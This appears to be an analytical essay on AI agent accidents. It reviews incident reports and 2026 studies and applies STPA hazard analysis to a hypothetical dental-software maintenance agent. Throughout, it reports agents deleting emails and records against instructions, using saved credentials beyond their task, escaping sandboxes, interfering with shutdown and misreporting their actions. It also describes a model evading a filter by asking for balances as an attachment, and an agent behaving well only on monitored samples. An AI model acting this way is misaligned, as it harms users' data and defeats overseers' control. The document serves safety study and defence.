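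Compaction can remove an instruction that the rest of the task depends on. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a test inbox. It worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent deleted more than 200 emails while she typed increasingly urgent orders to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. The test inbox could not have revealed the hazard because it was too small to fill the context.

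Controlled studies have since found the same pattern. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent obeys an instruction to wait for approval. The compacted summary then describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent deletes ten emails when the user asks it to continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. For models with very large context windows, scores on test tasks barely depended on when compaction happened, so a developer who watches only those scores would miss the problem.

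It is less clear how much of this the harness causes. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls compaction a problem of agent design and not of any model provider, because Codex requests its summaries in the same way whichever model it runs. That seems slightly too strong, because the model writes the summary and a better model might keep the prohibition. Models may also give less weight to an early instruction as a conversation grows, even when it is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) contrasts this explanation with its own, that compaction deletes the rule. An engineer needs to know which explanation applies, because copying the rule back after each compaction would fix deletion but might do little if the model is giving the rule less weight. Not every model makes the mistake. In 30 runs of Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the inbox case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna deleted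 nothing it shouldn't have.

When people lend an agent their own accounts, they create a hazard by giving it more authority than its task needs. Australia's government began investigating OpenAI in September 2026 because one of the company's agents had entered official health portals, among them one with statistics for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In the reconstruction of this incident, the browser holds a saved sign-in that opens a restricted area of the portal. Five models used it to enter that area in 14 of 15 sessions. A saved sign-in is harmless for a person who knows which pages they are supposed to open, and a browser tool will pass any test of whether it loads pages correctly. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that a range of agents seldom picked an obviously wrong tool and more often used a reasonable one on a resource that was irrelevant or off limits.

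Hazards can also arise when several agents act on each other's output. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents running in an evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any attacker directing them. In a smaller case, xAI's chatbot Grok relayed a message that somebody had sent in Morse code, which led to a transfer out of a cryptocurrency wallet. Testing a single agent reveals little about this hazard, because another agent has not yet written the dangerous input.

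### Rebuilding accidents with and without the hazard

News stories and users' complaints usually describe the damage and guess at the reason. Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, built a system called ROGUE-AI to test such guesses. They treat each report as a causal claim, in which an agent with a certain task, in an environment that contains a certain hazard, takes an action that causes harm. They build two copies of the situation, one with the hazard and one without, and run current models in both. For a model M, a harm h and a hazard H, they estimate

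τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

The "do" means the experimenters insert or remove the hazard themselves, instead of comparing situations that happened to differ. In the copy of the Replit reconstruction without the hazard, the tests use a temporary database.

Language models searched the web, collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. These checks led to corrections in 76 records. Two reports conflicted with their sources, including the one about the Swedish television season. The models rebuilt 96 of the 199 incidents that met the criteria for replication, producing 108 versions, and a model from a different company reviewed each one. Ordinary code then checked the files, database rows and outgoing messages for harm, because agents misreport what they have done.

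Five models ran each replication three times. They caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of those without it.

| Model | All replications | Without the hazard | No attacker | Instructions hidden in untrusted text | Explicit rule from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
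| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% | 30% |

The near-zero rates in the copies without the hazard provide hardly any evidence that the models were careful, because those copies offer little opportunity to do the harm in question. Wang and colleagues treated a pair of copies as valid only if a deliberately reckless script caused harm in the copy with the hazard and none in the copy without it. If the tests use a temporary database, for example, even a very careless agent can run them without touching live records. The low rates therefore partly reflect how the copies were built, and they confirm that the team built them properly.

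The comparison shows that the task alone seldom produced the harm by another route, and that removing the hazard was enough to prevent it. But it does not show how much of the responsibility belongs to the environment and how much to the model. The checks also required a careful script to get through the copy with the hazard without doing any damage. A careful enough agent therefore prevents the harm too, so by the logic of the experiment the agent's choice is also a cause.

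Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of their 108 replications. In the main runs, 51 of the 108 produced no harm with any of the five models. The team reran those 51 with older or weaker models, more steps, or details that the reports had left out, and 39 of them then produced the harm. In 23 of the 39, an older or weaker model was enough. The 89 per cent is therefore the share of reported accidents that could be reproduced with at least one model, including a few models that few people would now use for the job.

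Results for a single incident also depend on how the gaps in the report are filled. When a second model rebuilt eleven incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the accident repeated.

### Warnings, rules and missed hazards

The more informative runs left the hazard in place and changed what the model was told about it. For each model, Wang and colleagues selected the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most consistently, mostly ones without an attacker. With no help, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of these sessions. When the team added a note after every tool output naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent of sessions for the others. With an unrelated note of the same length, the rate was between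 83 and 98 per cent.

Repeating the rule in the user's message was much less effective than the warning. In the replications that had a rule to repeat, harm stayed between 67 and 80 per cent. In STAMP's terms, the warning corrected the language model's process model, whereas the repeated rule didn't explain why the next step would break it. A note that stated the fact but not its consequence left harm between 58 and 82 per cent, so for some models the note evidently had to state the consequence too.

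These figures are probably close to the best that warnings can do. Someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and a person who knows that the tests drop the production database would do better to point the tests at a different database. Warnings are more promising for conditions that software can detect without understanding them, such as an unexpectedly empty file.

To find the cause in individual sessions, the team cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times, with one thing changed. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed the harm. In most of these, the user's task had asked for the harmful step or the model had never seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, the model had apparently seen the hazard and repeated the harmful step whatever the team changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37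 of those 42.

ROGUE-AI also tested defences taken from the incident reports or the suppliers' fixes. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in only 3 of 237 defended sessions, and the other models did so in 4 to 7 per cent of theirs. The details of a defence mattered greatly. In one case, a tool changed its description after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description that the harness checked at each call.

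### Counting incidents

Security researchers have concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Wang and colleagues collected 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of them were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that did harm outside a demonstration, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard. The most common harm was loss of data.

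*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower proportion of safety failures without an adversary than Wang and colleagues' collection does. It contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Of these events, 92 were safety failures without an adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. A generative system took the action itself in 336 of the 487 events, and 81 of those 336 (24 per cent) harmed a real party. Of these 81 harmful cases, 34 (42 per cent) were safety failures without an adversary. The comparable share in Wang and colleagues' collection is 86 per cent.

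Definitions explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, and adding these to the real harms would lower the share of accidents without an attacker to 76 per cent. Their collection also starts in 2025 and covers only agents built on language models. Accidents without an attacker are common in both collections, but only one supports the claim that they make up most of the real harm.

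Neither catalogue can show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their 24 per cent depends heavily on how many vulnerabilities researchers chose to publish, since 285 of the 487 records are disclosures or research demonstrations and only 5 of those involved real harm. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that figure to 40 per cent. The registry records real harm in 54 per cent of cases involving fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those involving assistants, but the difference mostly reflects what researchers like to test, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations. Reports also rarely mention safeguards that worked. The registry's compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

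Counts like these are still useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case involves an attacker, so an agent with a perfect score might still wipe a shared database when no attacker is involved.

### Changing the model, then the harness

Wang and colleagues found that differences between replications explain 75 per cent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2 per cent. These percentages depend on what the team chose to vary, which was 108 deliberately diverse situations and five recent models from large companies. A wider range of models, including the small older ones that repeated many of the remaining accidents, would probably have increased the share explained by differences between models.

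*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a fixed situation. It defines an agent system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment. The 157 scenarios take place in a simulated office where the agent can list, read and write files. In one, the user asks for a summary of the rules for releasing software, then for a harmless correction, then mentions that the release is late, and finally asks the agent to remove the requirement for human approval. The agent fails if the file ends up in the unsafe state, whatever the agent says about it.

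In the same simple harness, nine models failed at very different rates, from 20.5 per cent of the risky requests for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Changing the harness usually made little difference. Gemini failed on 91 per cent in two other harnesses, GLM 5.1 ranged from 20.6 to 23.4 per cent, and Haiku's rate rose slightly to 24.4 per cent in Claude Code.

GPT-5.3 Codex was the exception. Its rate fell from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent when it ran in Codex, but in that set-up the agent rarely made the harmless changes either, so it was of little use. Bisconti and colleagues also use a second measure that accounts for this. They subtract how often an agent makes the unsafe change from how often it changes files when it should, then multiply the difference by its success rate on harmless tasks. On this measure GPT-5.3 Codex dropped from 68.5 to 0.6 per cent.

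These results don't show that harnesses are unimportant, because all the harnesses let the model rewrite the approval rule and none reliably enforced a boundary around such files. The user also asks for the unsafe change outright, so the scenarios mainly measure whether a model complies with a bad request. Each model ran each scenario only once, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

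Other tests find larger effects. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6 per cent in Nanobot. That benchmark includes stages that depend more on the surrounding software, such as configuring the harness and recovering from an incident. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) may explain the difference in results for coding agents. Weaker models did harm in every harness, while stronger models could do harm in one harness but not in another on the same task. It also found that equally competent models can differ sharply in safety, which it attributes to how developers trained them after pretraining.

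Comparisons between finished products can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports attack success rates of 1.3 per cent for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.8 per cent for Hermes Agent with Kimi K3. Because these products differ in both model and harness, the study also runs different models inside Claude Code.

### The argument that safety belongs to the system

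Bellay and colleagues at the Battelle Memorial Institute borrow a distinction from research on human error. The person approach traces an accident to a failing in whoever made the mistake and responds with education, awareness campaigns or discipline. The system approach expects people to err and changes their surroundings, with safer design beforehand and limits on the damage afterwards. For an agent, the person approach mainly means retraining the model. Their paper is a short proposal without experiments, but it contains most of an argument that the later studies let us check.

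Whether a tool call does harm depends on facts outside the model. The same command to run the tests can be harmless with one database and ruinous with another. This premise is hard to dispute, and ROGUE-AI's paired copies were designed to illustrate it. So no test of the model alone can establish that an agent is safe.

The evidence is mixed for the next premise, that the model often lacks those facts when it acts. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had never seen the hazard in 53 of the 208 harmful sessions, and a model also lacks information when compaction drops an instruction. But in 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, for instance as a list of files with zero bytes, and the models never named it as a danger before acting. Better feedback would not have been enough in those sessions unless it also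 explained what the evidence meant.

Bellay and colleagues add that training won't eliminate a model's mistakes. Large models are sensitive to context, so a small change in wording can produce a large change in behaviour. They also cite a theoretical argument that, except in trivial cases, nobody can strictly guarantee that a model will never produce prohibited outputs, and they compare models with tired or distracted workers, who forget safety instructions when they have too much to keep in mind. These arguments support the claim that the error rate will stay above zero, but they don't show that it will stay too high for a given job. That depends on how bad the mistakes are and how often the agent has the chance to make them.

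The last premise is that changes outside the model can prevent harm even when the model errs. ROGUE-AI's results with defences and the backups that saved the data at Replit support this. Together, these premises justify examining and protecting the whole system. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that neither the underlying model nor a written instruction is enough to keep an agent safe. The harness should classify actions by risk, refuse some, and require a person's approval for irreversible ones.

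### The model as a cause

Accidents also depend on the model's own dispositions. When nine models were given the same harness, files and requests, their failure rates differed by a factor of more than four. Models also behaved differently in the Replit reconstruction, the favourite example of people who hold the system view. Across all five models, agents wiped the records in about half the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of its 66. In a smaller comparison in the researchers' own harness, GPT-5.6-sol wiped the records in none of three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. In Claude Code, Sonnet wiped them in none of three, because it stopped to ask permission.

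Models also improve. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of the sessions in which it faced a hazard, while the five older models ranged from 15 to 35 per cent on the same 63 replications. It also no longer destroyed the iCloud files. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 other replications, so the comparison may be incomplete. If a supplier can remove a hazard's effect by shipping a better model, it is a mistake to treat the model as a fixed source of error.

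The second part of the objection, which is more troubling for designers, is that a capable model may work around a restriction. Bellay and colleagues themselves anticipate that an agent whose preferred action breaks a policy may reject the action at first, then rephrase it several times until a version gets through. Wang and colleagues' collection includes 27 incidents in which agents left the scope of their task, interfered with tests or shutdown, or escaped a sandbox, although 21 of those occurred in companies' own evaluations.

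Their tests of defences show that some restrictions are fragile. With checks such as lists of forbidden addresses and spending caps, harm occurred in 3 to 7 of about 150 sessions for each model. When the researchers kept the same harmful action but changed its form, harm occurred in 7 to 30 of about 70 sessions. In one replication, a filter scanned outgoing messages for account balances but didn't check attachments, and the altered request asked for the balances as an attachment. The researchers devised these changes themselves, but a model looking for a way around the checks could find the same ones.

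This changes the last premise of the argument. Controls outside the model can prevent harm, but how well they work depends partly on the model. A filter that prevents accidental mistakes may not stop a model that keeps trying. Removing the credential is more robust because rephrasing a request doesn't produce a password. Even then, a model with access to the right files may find another copy, as the PocketOS agent did. An engineer therefore can't certify a harness once and then run any model in it.

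The objection does not show that a good model is enough to make an agent safe. A model with excellent dispositions can still delete the wrong emails after compaction has removed the instruction to wait. The objection also does not apply to Bellay and colleagues, who point out that the system approach does not neglect the individual. Airlines train and examine their pilots as well as redesigning cockpits. The equivalent for agents is to test a specific model in a specific harness, with the credentials and data it will have in use, and to change one of these at a time when a test goes wrong.

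It is still unclear how much effort should go into each. None of these studies varies the model, the harness and the hazard together on a large scale. In the nearest attempt, Wang and colleagues ran ten of their replications three times each, both in commercial products and in their own harness. In the products, each of the two models tested caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. In the researchers' harness, one caused harm in 3 of 30 and the other in 4 of 30. All six harmful sessions in the products came from the iCloud placeholders. Both products finished the other nine replications, including the one based on Replit, without harm, so for these models and cases the remaining danger lay in one hazard that neither recognised.

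## Stating the losses and drawing the control structure

Wang and colleagues reconstructed accidents that had already happened. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, is meant for use before an accident happens. It has four steps: the analyst states the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for commands that could lead to a hazard, and works out why a controller might give them. The first two steps need no probabilities and little knowledge of machine learning, but they still deserve care because an analyst is unlikely to find problems with a controller she left out of the drawing.

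### A maintenance agent

Suppose a company of eight people sells appointment-booking software to dental practices and uses an agent to maintain it. The agent fixes bugs, updates software libraries and changes the structure of the databases when a new feature requires it. It works in a code repository and runs shell commands on one of the company's servers. From there it can reach the staging database, which holds made-up patients for testing, and the production database, which holds the real appointments. The agent has the passwords to both because it sometimes has to apply a change to production. It makes these changes with a migration tool, which compares the code with a database and alters the database to match. The agent also keeps notes in a memory file, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

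The company rents the model from one supplier and the databases from another, a hosting firm that backs them up every night. One developer supervises the agent alongside her other work. She writes its tasks and reviews its code. The harness also holds any command on a short list until she approves or rejects it, a check engineers call a gate.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas advise the analyst to begin with the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each answer into a loss. The practices value their records and a service that works during opening hours. Patients value their privacy and want to be treated on the right day. That gives four losses:

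- L-1: permanent destruction of customer records
- L-2: disclosure of customer records to outsiders
- L-3: an interruption of the booking service during opening hours
- L-4: missed or mistaken treatment because an appointment is wrong

A loss should not mention a component or a cause. "The agent deletes the records" is therefore a poor entry, because the practices would suffer the same loss if a fire at the hosting firm destroyed the records.

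Each hazard then names the system, the condition to prevent and the losses it can lead to, and reversing it gives the safety constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: An agent session can delete the only copy of customer records without anyone's approval | L-1, L-3 | SC-1: No agent session may delete the only copy of customer records without approval |
| H-2: Customer records are in a place where unauthorised people can read them | L-2 | SC-2: Customer records must stay in places that only authorised people can read |
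| H-3: The live service runs code that does not fit the structure of its database | L-3, L-4 | SC-3: The live code and the structure of its database must match |
| H-4: Production holds appointments that differ from what the practices entered | L-4 | SC-4: Appointments in production must match what the practices entered |

Stating the hazards this precisely already shows that H-1 can hold on an ordinary working day, even with good backups. The last backup ran the night before, so by mid-afternoon the day's new appointments exist only in production.

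Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", since "the agent behaves unsafely" doesn't specify what to prevent. They also recommend a second type of constraint, for when the hazard occurs despite the first. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives one of each type for an AI company that uses its own coding agent. The company's safeguards must match the model's capabilities at all times. If they don't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For H-1, the equivalent second constraint is that if a session becomes able to delete the only copy, the company must detect this and either make another copy or withdraw the access.

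### Telling a hazard from its causes

Analysts were applying this chain to language models before agents became common. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, considered a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. The loss was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard was a wrong answer. He listed component behaviors that might produce a wrong answer, such as a search step fetching irrelevant records, only after defining the loss and the hazard.

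Most people's first list for the maintenance agent would mix these levels. A failed disk at the hosting firm is a component failure. A developer approving a command without reading it and a model running the tests against production are also causes, although nothing has broken. H-1 could result from any of these causes or from others that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who wrote "the model disobeys" instead of H-1 might never ask what the test suite does to the database.

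An analyst can check a candidate hazard by imagining that a careless contractor with the same passwords has replaced the model. "A session can delete the only copy of customer records without anyone's approval" would still be true and alarming. But "The model invents the name of a table" would no longer make sense, so it belongs with the causes in a later step.

Access to production is harder to classify because it can lead to a loss, but the agent needs it for part of its job, much as an aircraft needs to fly. If the company had a person apply all changes to production, the agent would no longer need this access, and the analyst could list it as a hazard.

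### Where to draw the boundary

An analyst who puts only the model inside the system boundary can find out how often it chooses destructive commands and how well it follows instructions. She can then recommend a better model or clearer instructions. But she can't state H-1, because the databases and backups are outside her boundary.

Adding the harness brings in the passwords, the gate, the memory file and compaction. She can now discover that the developer's list omits the test command, although the tests clear whichever database they are connected to. If she extends the boundary to the whole company and what it buys from suppliers, she will also find that anyone with the production password can delete the backups, that nobody approves commands while the developer is on holiday, and that the supplier may withdraw the current version of the model.

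The widest boundary isn't always best. The company can't dictate the hosting firm's internal procedures, but it can keep a copy of the data elsewhere. A sensible boundary would therefore include the backups and treat those procedures as outside conditions that might turn out badly.

The boundary also affects whose losses count. Carlucci and colleagues draw theirs around the AI company and list six losses from its point of view, including the loss of proprietary information and of human control over its code. They keep society's losses separate because they think mixing the two would make the analysis too diffuse to act on, though they admit the company's view seems to understate the stakes. The dental software company faces a smaller version of the same choice. Its customers are the practices, and L-4 is on the list only because somebody counted the patients as stakeholders too.

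Carlucci and colleagues argue that model-level analysis alone would not have produced their findings, because the findings concern reviewers, delays and missing responsibilities. They did not run a model-level analysis of the same company for comparison. Their argument seems right for those findings, but a test of the model might well have found problems that their analysis missed.

### The control structure

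The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Leveson and Thomas derive this diagram from the constraints. The analyst gives each controller a responsibility, then asks which commands the controller needs to fulfil it, what its process model must contain to choose those commands correctly, and which feedback would supply that information. On an aircraft, for example, the unit that pulses the brakes during a skid has to detect the skid, so it needs feedback on wheel speeds.

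For the maintenance agent, with the higher levels of authority roughly at the top, the result might look like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director | Priorities, budget, choice of suppliers, permission for the agent to touch production | The developer's reports, customers' complaints |
| Model supplier | Release and withdrawal of model versions | Usage data, complaints |
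| Hosting firm | Making, restoring and expiring backups | Results of backup jobs, requests from anyone with the password |
| Developer | Tasks, standing instructions, approvals and refusals, harness settings, stopping a session | The agent's messages, approval requests, code changes to review |
| Harness | Running, holding or refusing a tool call | The text of the request, the developer's answer, the tool's output |
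| Model | Edits to code, shell commands, database queries, notes in the memory file | Tool output and the rest of its context |
| Migration tool | Adding, altering and dropping tables and columns | The code and the current structure of the connected database |

The repository, the two databases and the memory file sit at the bottom as controlled processes.

An arrow in such a drawing means that a command or a report can travel that way. Leveson and Thomas insist that it doesn't assume the command will be obeyed. Control also requires authority, so prompting somebody to act is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it. In the same way, the model's request for approval is feedback to the developer, even though it interrupts her work. Beginners worry about these distinctions more than they need to. An analyst who labels a command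 as feedback by mistake will usually find the same problem later, when she considers what happens if that feedback is late or missing.

Under SC-1, the developer is responsible for refusing any command that would delete the only copy of the records. To do that, she has to know which database the command will reach and whether another copy exists. If the approval request shows only the text of the command, she knows neither. The analyst can find this design fault from the drawing, before considering any bad commands.

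### When the harness is a controller

Leveson and Thomas use "control" only for decisions made to achieve a goal. They call a part that merely carries a command an actuator and a part that carries a reading a sensor, and they leave both out of the first drawing. A harness can be a controller, an actuator or a sensor. When it fetches a file the model has requested, it only carries the request and the result. If it holds a requested command because the command is on the developer's list, it is a controller, and its process model consists of that list and the text of the request.

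Giving the harness its own row as a controller leads an analyst to examine its decisions and ask what it would need to enforce SC-1. It would need the same two facts as the developer, and it has neither. It allows the command that runs the tests because the command's text matches nothing on the list.

Compaction is hard to classify because the harness determines what the model will receive. Since the harness does this to save space, not to enforce a safety constraint, compaction is probably best drawn as a feedback channel that loses information. If the harness also checked that certain rules had survived, it would be acting as a controller there too.

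*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model for hazard analysis. The drawing treats the model, the software that validates its output, a voting harness, the gate for exporting reports and the on-call engineer as separate controllers. The resulting hazards include a model call that never reaches the log and a report that is emailed while validation errors remain unresolved. Drawing the export gate as a controller, rather than as a channel that reports simply pass through, lets the analyst examine its decision to release a report.

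The level of detail determines how many of these parts get a row. Carlucci and colleagues include only three controllers in their STPA diagram: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the coding agent. In another analysis of the same imaginary company, they list fifteen, including the sandbox and the mechanism that checks commands against an allowlist. Starting with the short version is sensible, but leaving out the harness would hide too much at the dental software company, where it is the only thing between the model and production.

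### The model's process model

A thermostat's process model is a single stored number, but a language model's is spread over its weights (the numbers set in training), its context, any memory the harness loads, and the latest tool results. Memory and tool results reach the model through the context, but listing them separately is useful because they go wrong in different ways.

| Part | Example | How it goes stale | How it can be false from the start |
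|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tests normally use a disposable database | A software library changes after training | This company's tests use whichever database the settings name |
| Instructions and conversation | The developer's message that staging is free today | A colleague starts a customer demonstration on staging at noon | The developer pasted an error report from the wrong server |
| Memory file | "Staging is at db-2" | The hosting firm moves the databases, and db-2 is now production | The agent recorded a guess as a fact |
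| Tool results | A query finds no appointments | A practice enters some a minute later | The query used an account that cannot see them |

The developer can open the memory file and correct it, and she can read the context if the harness keeps it. She can only infer an assumption in the weights from what the model does, ideally in a test. The memory file needs particular attention because the model writes it. If the model guesses an address wrong and saves it, the note won't show that it was a guess when the harness loads it into a later session.

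The four parts can also contradict each other. The memory file may list db-2 as a staging database while a tool result shows that it holds real patient records. No fixed rule determines which one the model acts on, and the outcome may differ between models or between runs. For each fact that a dangerous command depends on, the analyst should therefore record where the model would get it and what else in the context might contradict it.

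*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model more narrowly, as the understanding the controller has acquired through training and fine-tuning. For an agent, this definition leaves out most of what an engineer can inspect or change.

The context shows which facts the model could have used, but not which ones influenced its choice. In many of the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, an earlier tool result had revealed the hazard. STAMP separates the process model from the control algorithm, the rule by which a controller chooses its commands. In a thermostat, the process model is a stored number and the control algorithm is a line of code. In a language model, the weights supply both background assumptions and the way the model chooses commands, so after a bad command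 it can be hard to tell whether the model had the facts wrong or had them right and chose badly.

### Developers, operators and regulators

Barrett and colleagues also draw the levels of control above the people who run an AI system. At the bottom of their hierarchy, a human controller oversees a process that contains the AI. The organisation's managers and executives sit above that person, and regulators and the law sit above them. Another sketch shows a different control system for each phase of the same AI's life, so it can include developers as well as operators.

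The study only sketches these upper layers. Its detailed analysis covers a human controller and an AI in operation, and leaves out management and regulation except where they affect the constraints that reach that controller. Some of its scenarios still begin in the upper layers. A regulator may have set no constraint because the technology moved too fast, or set one too vague for an operator to apply. People who should switch a system off may refuse because their business depends on it. An organisation may also relax a constraint after a period without incidents that was due only to luck.

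The study's worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose agent reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of its work. In one scenario, the agent can predict which messages the controllers will sample and behaves well only on those, so their process model is wrong even though they check diligently. In another, the agent has found better signs of a plot than the terms the controllers chose, and they make it less effective by forcing it back to those terms. Both scenarios are plausible. The study mostly puts known concerns in a useful order, and it did not involve a real system or compare its framework with any other.

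Carlucci and colleagues describe more of the company's upper layers. They combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and existing laws into a description of a typical AI company, then looked for gaps. For four types of action, including maintaining the access policy and pausing or restricting a model, they found no named person or team responsible. They found an officer with authority to expand a model's use before a full audit, but no counterpart with authority to reduce it. They stress that these are gaps in the public record, and the companies may well have filled them internally.

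The same question applies to the dental software company. Somebody wrote the list of commands that need approval, perhaps on the agent's first day. If nobody is responsible for updating it, the drawing lacks a controller above the gate. A data-protection regulator also belongs near the top. Its commands are rules and fines, and part of its feedback is the company's reports of leaks, so it may not learn of a leak the company missed.

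### Common errors in the drawing

The easiest mistake is to draw the commands carefully and assume the feedback. Much of what the developer learns about production comes from the agent's messages, so the feedback arrow should pass through the model, as it should have for Lemkin at Replit. An arrow straight from production to the developer labeled "status", the kind of vague label Leveson and Thomas warn against, would be falsely reassuring. Carlucci and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their internal agents after a session has ended. A warning may therefore arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code.

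Another mistake is to draw a person as a perfect monitor. Schulker avoided this by listing a human's failure to oversee the outputs among his 17 unsafe control actions, alongside software faults. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that even a careful reviewer may be misled, because the agent's explanation comes with its code and shapes what the reviewer expects to find. They have not tested this on real reviewers. The developer's row should at least record what she sees, when she sees it and what other work she is doing at the time.

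Analysts also tend to draw tools as passive, though some tools can take actions that no one requested. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front of him and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Similarly, if a model removes an unused field from the code, the migration tool may delete the matching column from production, even though neither the model nor the developer mentioned that column.

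## Finding unsafe control actions and turning them into enforceable rules

The control structure shows which commands each controller can give. In step three of STPA, the analyst identifies when each command could lead to a hazard, and in step four she identifies how that could happen. For an agent, the results help only if something other than the model can enforce them, so she must also turn them into rules that a program can check.

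### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Hardly any command is dangerous in every situation, because engineers would then leave it out of the design. An aircraft's automatic brakes must work on landing, but the same brake command during takeoff can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* therefore defines an unsafe control action as a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming worst-case surroundings. This can happen in four ways:

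- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Duration matters only for commands that last over time. A command with the wrong details, such as one for too little braking, is classified as a command that was given.

The maintenance agent's model can give a command to run a migration, which changes a database's structure to match the code, or to delete a resource, such as a database or a file. The existing list has no suitable hazard to link to the worst deletions, because H-1 describes what a session can do and is already true before the model issues any command. Leveson and Thomas advise adding or rewording a hazard when this happens. The analyst can add H-5: records that the practices entered are missing from every copy the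 company controls. This is a hazard rather than a loss because a supplier may have another copy.

| Type | Run a migration | Delete a resource |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The model does not run a migration when the live code already needs the new structure [H-3] | UCA-5: The model does not delete a copy of production records that it made on a server open to outsiders [H-2] |
| Given | UCA-2: The model runs a migration that drops a column when production holds the only copy of its contents [H-5] | UCA-6: The model deletes the production database when it holds appointments made since the last backup [H-5] |
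| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | UCA-3: The model runs a migration before the code that fits it goes live [H-3] | UCA-7: The model deletes an old database before all its records have reached the new one [H-5] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | UCA-4: The model interrupts a migration that is still moving records between tables [H-3, H-4] | Not applicable, because a deletion is a single command |

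Going through every box makes the analyst consider cases like UCA-5, in which an agent can do harm by not deleting something. People who worry about agents deleting things seldom think of these cases.

Each entry has five parts. In UCA-2 they are the controller (the model), the type (given), the command (a migration that drops a column), the context (production holds the only copy) and the hazard. Beginners often replace the context with an outcome, as in "the model runs a migration, which destroys data", or with a belief, as in "the model runs a migration when it takes production for staging". Leveson and Thomas want the context to give the true state of the system, because a false belief is only one of several possible causes of the unsafe action. They also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

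Each unsafe control action can be reversed to give a constraint on the controller. For example, the model must not run a migration that drops a column when production holds the only copy of that column's data. An engineer can program an equivalent constraint into a brake controller, but a company can only write it into a language model's instructions, which doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The company therefore needs to enforce the constraint in a part whose behaviour it does determine, such as the harness.

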